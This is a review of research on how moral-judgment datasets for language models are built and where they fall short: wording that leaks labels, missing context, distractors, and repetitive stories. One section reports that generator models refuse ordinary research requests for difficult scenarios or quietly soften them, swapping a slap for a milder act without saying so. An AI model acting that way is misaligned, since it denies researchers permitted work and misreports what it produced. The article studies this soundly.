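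The classifier's 51.6 percent means it changed its verdict on about half the items where it should have, which is different from guessing. A classifier that ignored the edits would repeat its old answers, nearly all of which had become wrong, and score close to zero. Accuracy was lowest when the edit changed an object (26 percent on 23 items) and highest when it changed the setting (71 percent on 35). The classifier also received the consequences, so if an edit reversed the right answer but left the old happy or unhappy ending in place, that ending was a strong cue for keeping the old verdict.

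The project is more useful as a demonstration than as a measurement. Fitzgerald wrote it in four weeks for an AI alignment course run by BlueDot Impact, where it was runner-up for a prize. He made the factual edits and assigned the new labels himself, and with 188 items the margin of error is about seven points either way. Crowd workers wrote the stories and the classifier had been trained on them, so the result does not isolate the effect of machine authorship or show how a chatbot would respond to an item it had not seen before.

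### Changing the wording and keeping the facts

The opposite edit keeps the facts the same but uses loaded language. According to Kilov and colleagues, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman showed in 2022 that language models could outscore people on ethics datasets while making moral errors that people rarely make, and that rewording a case without changing its moral content could reverse the models' verdicts. Those models are several generations old, so the finding is now mainly of historical interest. It is the reason many researchers stopped taking high scores on ethics datasets at face value.

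Fitzgerald also ran a version of this test. He edited 328 items so that the text suggested the wrong verdict, and kept the original labels. Accuracy dropped from 99.55 to 71.7 percent. The classifier got 77 percent right when the text stated the wrong verdict outright, for example that a man "behaves morally" in shooting someone over a parking space, and 59 percent when the wording only implied it. Fitzgerald suspects that the implied edits lowered accuracy more because they also changed the facts a little, so the 59 percent figure probably overstates the effect of wording.

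In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) gave 14 open-weight models 227 pairs of short phrases to continue, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Each phrase ended in either "is morally" or "is". Some of the internal patterns that earlier work would have labelled moral responded mostly to the word "morally" and much less to what the phrase was about.

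The components that moved the verdict, by contrast, did so with or without the cue word, and as much for rude or imprudent acts as for immoral ones. Liga and colleagues also removed ten of these components while a model read scenarios from ETHICS. The difference between its judgments of acceptable and unacceptable scenarios shrank by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent when they removed ten at random. This is evidence against the idea that models only react to moral vocabulary. However, the models were small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The cue word "morally" also indicates the subject of a question without hinting at the answer, so the study provides little evidence about words like "selflessly".

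Anyone repeating these tests on current models would need a control, since models also change some of their choices when only the form of the question changes. The effect can be attributed to the loaded words only if they change more verdicts than a neutral paraphrase does.

### Moral words as information

One objection is that moral words often state facts. "She lied to him" means that she said something false and intended him to believe it. Without the word "lied", the case may change, because she might have been mistaken. Philosophers call words such as "cruel" or "selfless" thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. In the pair from Liga and colleagues, "comforting" and "mocking" are loaded words, but they are also the only difference between the two acts.

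Fitzgerald faces the same difficulty. Throwing away children's clothes and throwing away clothes "that could have gone to impoverished children" might be the same act, but the longer phrase suggests that someone could easily have donated them. He allowed an edit if two witnesses in court could describe the same event with the two phrases, and he concedes that perhaps no two different phrases describe exactly the same action.

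The objection is strong against deleting every moral word, but weaker against replacing one with the facts behind it. "She lied" can become "she told him the cheque was in the post, and it was still in her drawer", which keeps everything relevant and leaves the reader to recognise the lie. "Selflessly" is harder to replace because it tells the reader that Maria wants nothing in return, which nobody can guarantee in real life. Whether to keep the word depends on the purpose of the test. A test of how a model weighs known motives against family peace may state them, but a test of whether a model can judge a family quarrel should leave the motives uncertain.

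Human verdicts can help settle whether loaded wording in a particular scenario sways a model or gives it relevant information. If a panel gives the same verdicts on the loaded and plain versions but the model's verdicts change, the wording swayed the model without adding anything people needed. If both change, the wording probably carried information, although loaded wording can sway people too.

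Lists of moral words can't identify wording that gives the answer away. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a collection of texts with hand-marked passages of moralizing, doesn't treat the presence of a moral word as enough to make a passage moralizing, and it includes words such as "guise" that moralize only in context. In the forum post, the sister-in-law's message about "putting a price on Mum" is a moral accusation, but hardly any of its words would be on such a list. The message also isn't a leak, because it comes from a character with a stake in the quarrel. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues used a keyword dictionary to sort models' explanations of their judgments by moral concern, such as care or loyalty. The dictionary matched the intended concern 56 percent of the time.

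### Do machine-written items leak more?

Nobody appears to have measured this for moral scenarios. The nearest evidence is Proebsting and Poliak's comparison on natural language inference, where model-written sentences gave away their labels more often than sentences written by crowd workers. The words that gave the labels away were also fewer and stronger in the model-written sentences. A classifier limited to ten words scored above 60 percent on each model-written set, but on the crowd workers' sentences it barely beat always guessing the most common answer.

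Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on the other models' sentences than on those written by crowd workers, which suggests that the models' sentences share some patterns. If that holds for moral scenarios, using two models to generate them, as Yuan and colleagues did, would not stop the wording from giving away the answer.

Individual examples don't show that this problem is particular to language models, because people also write scenarios whose wording gives the answer away. In the Heinz dilemma, written long before chatbots existed, a druggist charges ten times what a life-saving drug cost him to make and says he is "going to make money from it", so few readers will side with him.

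Whether one writer supplies both the story and the answer may predict giveaway wording better than whether a machine wrote the story. A generator that fills a slot marked "action that breaks the rule" is given the verdict before it writes the sentence, and so were the crowd workers who wrote immoral actions for Moral Stories. People who post on forums also slant their wording, usually in their own favour, but strangers supply the verdict afterwards and can disagree.

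## Missing background, uncertainty and irrelevant detail

A writer who supplies both the story and the answer also decides what the reader gets to know. Maria's story most visibly lacks irrelevant detail, such as the cat that needs a vet. A scenario without any can't test moral sensitivity, because every fact in it is relevant. Maria's story also has no open questions. Readers can't tell from the forum post whether Paul could afford to cover a day's pay, but David is a successful businessman, so he presumably could. A scenario without such gaps can't test whether a model notices that it knows too little to judge. Finally, Maria and David have almost no past. Paul's silence at Easter looks mean until one remembers that his sister lived rent free at their mother's for three years, so he may think they are already even. A scenario without history can't test whether a model understands what an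 act means between these particular people.

Each omission needs a different test. Adding irrelevant detail should not change the model's verdict, while adding history may rightly change it. When a fact is missing, the model should ask for it, or at least say what its answer depends on.

Generators leave this material out partly because researchers tell them to. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), which compares models' moral judgments across languages, screened every generated vignette against seven criteria, including "moral clarity" and word limits, and flagged any that failed one for revision. A story as untidy as the forum post would probably have failed. Human vignette writers cut such detail too, so tidiness alone is not a sign of machine authorship.

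### Published vignettes against untidy ones

Kilov and colleagues tried to measure how much tidy vignettes make language models look better than they are. They tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. They began with 12 published vignettes, three each from DailyDilemmas, OffTheRails, Moral Stories and a 2023 paper by Rao and colleagues. The three from Rao and colleagues include the Heinz dilemma.

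For each vignette, each model listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each one mattered, said what the character should do, and named other information that might be relevant. Twenty-two people recruited online answered the same questions for three vignettes each.

Next, 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. A rater saw two answers to the same vignette, described only as coming from two "participants", and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. Every pairing of the seven sources (six models and the people) came up at least eight times per vignette, for 2,016 comparisons. The researchers analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source a score β such that the probability of source i beating source j is

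P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

The human answers are the baseline, with a score of zero. GPT-4o scored 0.33 at finding relevant features, so raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 percent of the time. o1 (0.24), DeepSeek V3 (0.17) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.14) also beat the human answers on this task. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks.

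For the other experiment, the team took 30 third-person stories from an unpublished collection of 351. GPT-4o removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant detail, and an independent moral philosopher picked the best 12. In one, Ethan volunteers at a cat rescue and visits a family that wants to adopt. The children are thin and have holes in their clothes. The story also includes recent rain, a passing train, barking dogs and Ethan's height. He has already reported that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and the question is whether he should do anything more.

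The researchers added answers from professional philosophers, recruited 586 new raters and collected 2,688 comparisons. This time three models did significantly worse than people at finding relevant features: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.35), Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.21) and DeepSeek V3 (−0.14). Raters would prefer the human answer to Claude's about 59 percent of the time. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing the features. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly from people on either task, and no model did in giving reasons or reaching conclusions. Gemini was better than people at naming missing information.

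The philosophers did no better than the lay answerers on any task. Either training in moral philosophy doesn't improve answers to cases like these, or lay raters don't recognise the improvement. The raters agreed with one another only moderately. On average, 73 percent of them sided with the majority on a given pair, compared with about 64 percent if eight people chose at random.

### What else differed between the two sets

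Kilov and colleagues conclude that current tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning, because the models don't have to work out which details matter. The experiments fit that conclusion but don't establish it, since no vignette appeared both with and without irrelevant detail. The two sets of vignettes also differed in subject, and the published cases may have been in the models' training data.

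The choice of human answers is a larger problem. For each vignette, the researchers picked the best of four to six human answers, favouring those with the most extensive and persuasive justifications, but used the first answer from each model. This put the models at a disadvantage in both experiments. Their good results on the published vignettes are therefore more impressive, but "worse than humans" on the new vignettes means worse than the best of several human answers.

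The human answers to the new vignettes also came from 22 separately recruited people. Every score is relative to the human answers, so better human answers would lower all the models' scores by the same amount, even if no model had got worse. The raters had changed too, from mostly North Americans to mostly people in Britain.

GPT-4o both edited the new vignettes and answered them, and a model might find its own padding easy to recognise. Three models fell behind and GPT-4o was not one of them, but two models that had no part in the editing also kept up. The padding follows a pattern. Of the 12 stories, three mention a smell, three the weather and three the main character's sexual orientation. Irrelevant detail in real accounts is harder to spot because it looks as if it could matter. Conversely, the boiler in the forum post seems irrelevant but turns out to be part of the quarrel.

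The experiments provide little evidence about machine authorship. A model wrote half of the 12 published vignettes and people wrote the rest, but the analysis pooled them. The new vignettes were existing stories that a model had edited. Three vignettes per source would have been too few to show a difference, even if the analysis had separated them.

### Emotional passages before the question

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) kept the scenarios fixed and changed only what came before them. They drew on psychology experiments in which people helped strangers more when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less near a noisy lawnmower. They chose ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant passages from a collection of short personal stories that people had rated for pleasantness. They left out anything extreme, such as a death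 in the family, because it could excuse someone from an ordinary duty. They put each passage before a scenario, with the word "Later" in between. A separate set of 30 images had weaker effects.

The researchers tested three small models, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, and the much larger GPT-4.1. On MoralChoice, they allowed only a few tokens of output, so the models had to answer immediately. They measured the probability a model gave to the action that kept a moral rule, as a share of the total probability it gave to the two actions.

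Unpleasant passages lowered this probability most. For Llama 3.2 3B on the clear-cut items, it fell by an average of more than 30 percentage points. The paper's headline claim that distractors can shift judgments by over 30 percent comes from this result, for one small model. Llama's probability also fell after pleasant and neutral passages. The largest average drop for any model on those items was a little over 10 points when measured against neutral passages instead of no passage, so much of Llama's drop came from adding any passage.

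The researchers also used 500 one-line questions about whether an action is wrong, and 250 Reddit posts. Unpleasant passages made the small models more disapproving of other people, and Qwen3 4B became over 20 points more likely to call an action wrong. GPT-4.1 shifted significantly on the clear MoralChoice items. Compared with the version without a passage, it did not shift significantly on the hard items or in its disapproval on the other two datasets.

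The effects were less consistent on the Reddit posts, possibly in part because of length. The average passage was 941 characters long, about 16 times as long as a one-line question but less than half as long as a post. If length does matter, very short generated items may make models seem more easily swayed by irrelevant text than they are.

Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and for Gemma and Llama it made the effect larger. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect without removing it. In one reasoning trace, Qwen3 4B treated the earlier passage as a clue to the user's mood and tried to predict what a person in that mood would do. A reader who expects every sentence to matter could do the same, and this might be reasonable, since the prompt presents the passage as part of one continuing story. The researchers did not show the same passages to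 people, and they concede that moral irrelevance is a matter of judgment.

### MORPH-1K

A year after the paired comparisons, several of the same researchers reached a more hopeful result. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) built MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 machine-written cases, to check whether a model names the same morally relevant features after noise is added to a case. This check needs no reference answers, human raters or model acting as judge.

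The cases come from a grid. Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral concerns, has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each has an opposite, such as harm for care, which gives ten poles. A case could draw on one pole or on two from different foundations, which gives 50 combinations (10 single poles and 40 pairs). The researchers crossed these with four social settings: personal relations, work, public institutions, and dealings with people outside one's own group. They planned about five cases for each of the resulting 200 cells.

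Claude Opus 4.6 drew up themes for each pole from a dictionary of words that people associate with moral concerns. GPT-5.4 then wrote 4,532 vignettes. It was told to write each as a single paragraph of roughly 90 to 120 words, in a neutral tone and an everyday setting, with a "clear moral tension". Software scored each vignette against the dictionary and rejected 318, including any whose ratio of moral to non-moral words was below 1. The researchers then chose the remaining vignettes that scored highest for the intended foundation, to favour "the clearest exemplars".

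The filter therefore favored the kind of moral vocabulary that Kilov and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove in 2025. MORPH-1K's clean cases may be even tidier than ordinary generated vignettes.

The researchers added noise in three ways. They put either one of Shaw's emotional passages or an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot before the case, or they had GPT-5.4 write irrelevant details into the story. They kept an edited version only if its share of moral words had fallen. A further edit added details that might matter in another case but not in this one. Two experts checked 30 edited vignettes and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

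Eight models from 2026 listed the morally relevant features of every case, with and without the noise: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. To compare two lists, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The similarity of two such lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

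cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when they point the same way. For each feature on one list, they found the closest match on the other, and then averaged the matches.

Two lists about moral problems will look somewhat alike whatever the problems are, so the researchers calculated a floor for each model by measuring the similarity between its answers to unrelated cases. The floors ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. The similarity between answers with and without noise ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, at least 0.16 above the model's own floor in every condition. They also tested a much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which scored at or below the average floor of 0.61 in several conditions, so the measure can detect a failure.

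Noise did change how many features the models listed, significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues read this as a change in format, with the same content divided into more or fewer points. They acknowledge that some changes could be moral ones that their measure is too coarse to detect. For example, suppose a model names six features of the forum case. With noise added, five of them still have a match scoring 0.9, but the model has dropped the three years' free rent, whose nearest remaining match scores 0.5. The average is 0.83, well inside the range the researchers report, although the model has lost the fact that may explain Paul's silence.

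The main comparison also has a lower baseline but no upper one. Giving a model the same clean case twice and comparing the answers would show how much they vary without any noise, and so whether 0.86 is as high as the measure can be expected to go.

The researchers acknowledge that stability is different from correctness. A model that gave the same generic list for every case would be perfectly stable but have no moral sensitivity. Citing earlier work, they assume that models do well on clean cases, but the floor and the noisy lists don't test this. Two of the evaluated models also helped make the cases. GPT-5.4 wrote both the stories and the added details, so the noise may have been a kind that language models can easily ignore.

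### How the results fit together

The findings look contradictory only if all three studies measured the same thing, which they didn't:

| | Untidy vignettes (2025) | Emotional passages (2026) | MORPH-1K (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six from 2024 and early 2025 | Three small ones and GPT-4.1 | Eight from 2026 |
| Noise | Detail written into the story, loaded words removed | A passage before the scenario | Added detail, passages or chats, original wording kept |
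| Task | List and weigh features, then decide | Choose an action or a verdict | List features |
| Comparison | Hand-picked human answers | Same model without the passage | Same model without the noise |
| Result | Three models worse at finding features | Large shifts in small models | Much the same features |

The simplest explanation is that the models differ. Those in MORPH-1K are newer, and the researchers set them to reason at length, which Shaw and colleagues found to reduce the effect of distractors. Another is that MORPH-1K kept the original wording. GPT-5.4 was told not to change any existing words, so a model reading the noisy version could still look for sentences with moral vocabulary. In 2025, GPT-4o had removed many of those cues.

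A model that is stable across the clean and noisy versions of a scenario can also be worse than people, since it may overlook the same fact in both. It can also name the right features and then choose badly. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether models name the right features. They used MoReBench, a set of dilemmas with rubrics in which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points when asked to write their own rubrics for 100 of the cases, but only 68 to 72 percent when they discussed a case.

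Llama 3.2 3B, whose choices had shifted by more than 30 points after an unpleasant passage, scored 81 percent in the rubric-writing test. So a model may be able to list most of what matters and still change its choice because of something irrelevant. The rubric test could also be easy, since a model this small came so close to the leading ones. A long list catches more points than a short discussion, and the models' rubrics contained many points that the philosophers' did not. MoReBench's cases are carefully prepared, so the result doesn't show that models can find the relevant facts in an untidy case.

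Nobody has yet given the same models tidy and untidy versions of the same stories and measured features, verdicts and human answers together. Until then, the safest reading is that irrelevant detail is a problem for small models and older ones, and that leading models from 2026 can handle artificial irrelevant detail.

### Asking for what is missing

In 2025 Kilov and colleagues wrote that few studies had tested whether models recognise when they need more information, and named *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) as the exception. The system in that paper worked with Delphi, an earlier model that judged short descriptions of actions as good, acceptable or bad. Offering someone a cup of coffee is kind if they are a colleague and irresponsible if they are a toddler, but Delphi gave a verdict without that information.

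ClarifyDelphi learned to ask a question before judging. During training, it proposed a question, and another model invented two answers, one that should strengthen the usual verdict and one that should weaken it. Delphi then judged the action again with each answer added. The more its two verdicts differed, the larger ClarifyDelphi's reward. The researchers measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which builds on the entropy H used earlier for votes:

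JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)], where M is the average of P and Q

With only two possible verdicts, good and bad, the divergence is 0.53 bits if one answer to "Who did you offer it to?" leads Delphi to assign a 90 percent probability to "good" and another leads it to assign 90 percent to "bad". If two answers to "When did you offer it?" lead it to assign 90 percent and 80 percent to "good", the divergence is only 0.01 bits, so the question is hardly worth asking.

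To train the system, the researchers had five crowd workers write a question about each of 6,425 short situations. More than one worker asked exactly the same question in only 10 percent of the situations. Some gaps were obvious, though. When told that Jeff ignored a comment and laughed about it with his boss, four of the five workers asked what the comment was.

On 500 test situations, raters could think of both an answer that would support their verdict and one that would reverse it for 44 percent of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 37 percent for a system that always asked a "why" question. The small gap suggests that short moral scenarios most often lack the motive, which Maria's story already includes with the word "selflessly". ClarifyDelphi always asked something, so the study did not test whether a system can tell when a question is needed.

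Today's chatbots can ask questions without special training, but it is unclear how often they do so when a moral case is incomplete. The fifth question in Kilov and colleagues' experiments asked models what else would be relevant. On the published vignettes, four of the six models answered this question better than humans did. This shows that they can name missing facts when prompted, but not that they would ask for those facts if a user only wanted a verdict.

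Work outside ethics suggests that models can recognise missing information much more often than they ask for it. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) gave reasoning models problems with a missing premise or a missing goal. The models asked for information about 25 percent of the time, and about 50 percent when the prompt told them to ask. When they did ask, they usually asked about what was missing. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise an ambiguous question when asked directly, but seldom raised the problem themselves. Adding retrieved documents to the prompt made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. If the same holds for moral cases, a longer story might make a model more willing to judge without asking for the information it needs.

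The format of most moral tests hides this behaviour. A model that must choose between Action A and Action B can't reply that the answer depends on what David earns. But one of the Reddit forum's five verdicts is that the judge needs more information, and Shaw and colleagues kept that option when they used the posts.

### Facts and history that should change the verdict

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adds information that should settle the choice. In one of its three scenarios, a financial company has told its AI agent to send customers a link to the privacy policy, but a customer wants a direct answer. In some versions, the customer cites the law that authorises the agent to disclose the information. In others, the company's internal documents turn out to contain errors, so only the link is correct. One option is then better for everyone, so there is a right answer. This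 tests whether a model uses a decisive fact it is given. The model has little room to ask a question, because software reads its choice from its next reply.

History needs a similar test. MORPH-1K can't provide one because its method counts any change in the answer as a failure. Its chat histories are also unrelated to the case by design, so a model does well by ignoring them. A researcher could instead write two versions of Maria's story, one in which Maria had lived in Eleanor's house rent free for three years after a divorce, and one in which David had. If a panel of people gave different verdicts on the two versions and a model gave the same verdict on both, the model would have failed to account for the history.

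Having a language model write the history could bring the old problem back. If the prompt asks for a past that changes the answer, the model will probably write one clear fact that favors one side. In the forum post, by contrast, the free rent counts against the writer, the lost day's pay counts for her, and the boiler counts for Paul, and she and Paul have never agreed on what any of it is worth.

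## Topics left out, toned down or told in stock form

Maria's story is about fairness and tiredness, however a generator words it. But some exhausted carers slap the person they look after, and a test of moral judgment about families ought to contain a few such cases. Suppose a researcher asks a generator for a scenario in which Maria has slapped her mother and David, who has found out, must decide what to do.

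Suppose a researcher asks a model for a scenario in which David faces a hard decision because Maria slapped someone. The model may refuse, in which case the researcher's script moves on and the finished dataset omits this kind of case. It may soften the case by writing that Maria "lost her patience" one evening and felt terrible afterwards, which keeps the topic in name but removes the slap that makes David's decision hard. Or it may write the case as asked but repeat the dedicated nurse, successful brother and kitchen table from the last thirty stories.

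All three are faults of the dataset as a whole, so reading one item will not reveal them. A mild story about a tired carer is a problem only if every story about carers is mild. Omissions are especially easy to miss. Researchers can count how often an evaluated model refuses to answer, as Scherrer and colleagues did for MoralChoice, but a generator's refusal to write leaves no item in the dataset, so the gap is visible only if someone kept a record of the failed requests.

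### How safety tuning can change a story

A request for a scenario about a parent being slapped uses many of the same words as the harmful requests that safety tuning teaches a model to refuse, but its purpose is different. If the training ties refusal to the words more than to the purpose, the model will refuse both.

A model can also comply in part, and training that prefers harmless replies may reward this too. In Maria's case, the model could do this in at least three ways. It could use a euphemism, such as "things got heated". It could add a moral, in which Maria joins a support group and learns that it is brave to ask for help, which also reveals the verdict. Or it could replace the act with a milder one without flagging the change, so that Maria forgets her mother's lunch. The replacement is the hardest to catch because the text is fluent, on topic and in the right format, so it passes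 the usual filters.

The studies below mostly compare finished models with one another, so they can show that refusal and softening happen, but not that safety tuning causes them.

### How often generators refuse or soften

The only direct evidence about moral scenarios comes from an old model. For *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) took 514 words for bad conduct from a Chinese dictionary of moral terms and had GPT-3.5 write a scenario in Chinese for each. They read every result and found that most of the words GPT-3.5 refused were extreme, such as "suicide", which fits the idea that vocabulary triggers refusal. They do not report how many words it refused. For reasons unrelated to safety, GPT-3.5 also misunderstood, or understood only superficially, 90 Chinese idioms, which make up more than a sixth of the list.

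Liu and colleagues filled both gaps with Ernie Bot, a Chinese model, and deleted some scenarios with obvious logical errors, which left 472. The most extreme scenarios therefore had a different writer from the rest, so if models answer them differently, the reason could be the topic or the writer. A version of Ernie was also one of the four evaluated models.

Better numbers exist for hate speech, which researchers generate to train detectors. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sent eight generators the same 155,380 requests for favourable and unfavourable views of 34 identity groups. The share that produced a usable text ranged from 12.3 percent for Claude 3 Haiku to 99.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 20.1 percent and GPT-4o mini at 70.5 percent. A search for refusal phrases missed some refusals. A second filter caught a further 8.6 percent of outputs,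 which added a disclaimer or discussed hate speech in the abstract. So a dataset's coverage of an unpleasant topic can depend heavily on which model wrote it.

The same data suggest that some models softened their texts. A panel of six automated judges labelled about 4 percent of the usable texts from the three commercial models as hateful, compared with 15 to 19 percent for the five open-weight models. No model could have come near 100 percent, because half the requests asked for favourable views and an unfavourable view need not be hateful. Although the three commercial models were also among the judges, a fourfold difference on identical requests is hard to explain unless some generators wrote milder texts than others.

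Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked leading models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model listed each performance's departures from the character, and the score started at 5 and fell with their number and severity. Moral paragons averaged 3.21, well-meaning but flawed characters 3.14, self-serving ones 2.71 and villains 2.62.

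The largest drop in role-play scores came with selfish characters, who are the usual wrongdoers in everyday dilemmas. Models did worst at deceit and manipulation, and often replaced subtle malice with open aggression. In a story about Maria's family, a brother who is meant to gently talk his mother into changing her will might shout at her instead. Yi and colleagues hypothesize that safety tuning causes this pattern. However, the study tested playing characters rather than writing scenarios, and a language model did the scoring.

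Generators do write about serious matters. GPT-4 wrote the DailyDilemmas story about the couple and the abortion, and in one of Liu's scenarios a lawyer finds evidence that could prove a client guilty of murder. The killing happens before that story begins, and the lawyer only has to decide what to do with the evidence. Nobody appears to have checked by counting whether generators usually keep the worst events outside the action of the story.

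### The same people in the same places

Liu and colleagues also noticed that GPT-3.5 used certain jobs repeatedly. In the final set, company managers appear 54 times, police officers 39, teachers 34 and lawyers 23. The 15 most frequent occupations include bank clerks and marriage counsellors, but no drivers, cleaners, farmers or factory workers. Some of this may come from the word list, since one of the dictionary's four categories is morality at work. There was also no human-written set for comparison.

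It is less clear whether the stock characters change the models' verdicts. When Liu and colleagues swapped the characters' genders, ChatGLM, the least consistent of the four models, made the same choice in 87 percent of cases. But when they asked it the same question three times, it chose the same way every time in only 56 percent of cases, so much of the apparent gender effect could be chance.

Newer models repeat themselves at least as much when the prompt gives them little direction. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and an OLMo model, using bare prompts such as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of the same 11 words. Just over half contained a lighthouse, and 26.5 percent had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as common in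 the stories as in a collection of contemporary novels.

OLMo's training data are public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. Of the 78,958 stories in the later stages of its training, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3 percent in the stage where the model learns from example replies, 8 percent in the later preference-training stage and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement-learning stage. Many of the other stories involved copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models towards the safest stories available. If so, one process could produce both softening and repetition, because avoiding risky material leaves a narrower range of stories.

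Models reuse plots as well as names. In *Echoes in AI* (2025), GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations of a short story by Kafka, and 16 of them used a bakery as a landmark. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), popular Chinese models continued novels, and their plots kept following the same three steps: a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories by ten models with stories people wrote on a Reddit forum. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. Stories by the leading models resembled individual human stories but were less varied as a group, so a reviewer who approves generated scenarios one at a time could easily miss the lack of variety.

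Neither telling the models what to avoid nor raising the temperature (a setting that makes word choice more random) meaningfully reduced the sameness that D K and Hatzel measured. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which covers 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages, finds that banning a fixed list of names only moves the repetition to other names. A better way of sampling names removed 89 percent of the concentration of names but left the plots as similar as before.

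These stories were not moral scenarios, and most prompts for moral scenarios give more direction than "Write a story." Some also remove variety on purpose. The prompt in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* asks for generic names and places to avoid references to particular cultures. That keeps stereotypes out, but it also removes facts that matter. David's absence would mean something different in a family where everyone expects the eldest son to look after his mother. Clausen and colleagues expect generated data to reproduce the generator's biases, though they mention the argument that it could be more diverse than Reddit posts or crowd work.

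### What a missing topic does to a score

Suppose a researcher plans 200 items on caring for a parent, 50 on each of four topics, and the generator refuses every request about harm to the parent. Two models take the test:

| Topic | Items | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing costs | 50 | 45 | 43 |
| Sharing time | 50 | 45 | 43 |
| Giving a parent bad news | 50 | 45 | 43 |
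| Harm to the parent | 50 | 20 | 43 |
| All four topics | 200 | 155 (77.5%) | 172 (86%) |
| Without harm to the parent | 150 | 135 (90%) | 129 (86%) |

Model A is worse than Model B on the test as planned and better on the test as built. If the missing topic makes up a share w of the domain, and a model's accuracy is a on the topics present and m on the missing one, the omission changes its score by

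w × (a − m)

For Model A this is 0.25 × (0.90 − 0.40), or 12.5 points. The change can never exceed w, so leaving out a topic that makes up 2 percent of the domain raises a score by at most two points. The omission can still be serious if that topic is the one where bad advice does the most damage.

Softening can produce the same 90 percent. If the generator writes all 50 items about harm but turns every slap into a raised voice, Model A might get 45 right, and a table of results by topic would look complete.

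Repeating stories makes the score less reliable. A model that is right 90 percent of the time has a standard error of about 4 points on 50 independent items. If those items are five stories with the names changed, and the model treats all versions of a story alike, the standard error is about 13 points.

### Measuring coverage

The most common measure of coverage is the share of cells filled in a planned grid. The grid that Yuan and colleagues used, 23 areas of life by four conflicts of values, has 92 cells. Such a grid is almost always full, because each item takes its label from the request. The softened story about Maria's raised voice would still count under "harm to the parent". The measure also misses any topic that the grid lacks. The 23 areas came from scenarios that GPT-3.5 had proposed, so an area of life it never brought up would be missing from the grid, and coverage could still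 be 100 percent.

Prompts sometimes show which content researchers expect a model to leave out or write poorly. The rules in *From Stability to Inconsistency* require each option to represent one moral concern, and require sanctity, loyalty and liberty to be represented "especially accurately". Galatolo and colleagues told their generator to list all relevant actions, even unethical ones. Such instructions may help, but only someone who reads the items without seeing their labels can check whether they worked.

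Another approach is to sort the finished items into themes and count them. A plain count is easy to fool. If 41 of 50 items are about sharing costs and nine other themes have one item each, the count is ten. Using the entropy H from earlier, with the themes in place of the verdicts, the effective number of themes is

2^H

which is 10 when the items are spread evenly and about 2.4 here. This still depends on how finely someone divides the themes, since "family duty" and "caring for a parent" may be two names for one plot. Counting distinct words doesn't solve the problem, because, as *Echoes in AI* points out, the same idea can recur in different words.

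Embeddings avoid the need for labels. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of their embeddings, and a larger average distance between each item and its nearest neighbour means fewer near copies. Fill distance looks for holes instead. For every text in a large pool, it takes the distance to the closest selected text and reports the largest of these:

fill distance = max over x in the pool of [ min over s in the selection of (1 − cos(x, s)) ]

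Zhang and colleagues used both measures to pick 2,285 descriptions of imaginary speakers from a pool of 457,000. They repeatedly added the description farthest from those already chosen. Compared with a random choice, this lowered the fill distance from 0.78 to 0.69 and raised the average nearest-neighbour distance from 0.31 to 0.42.

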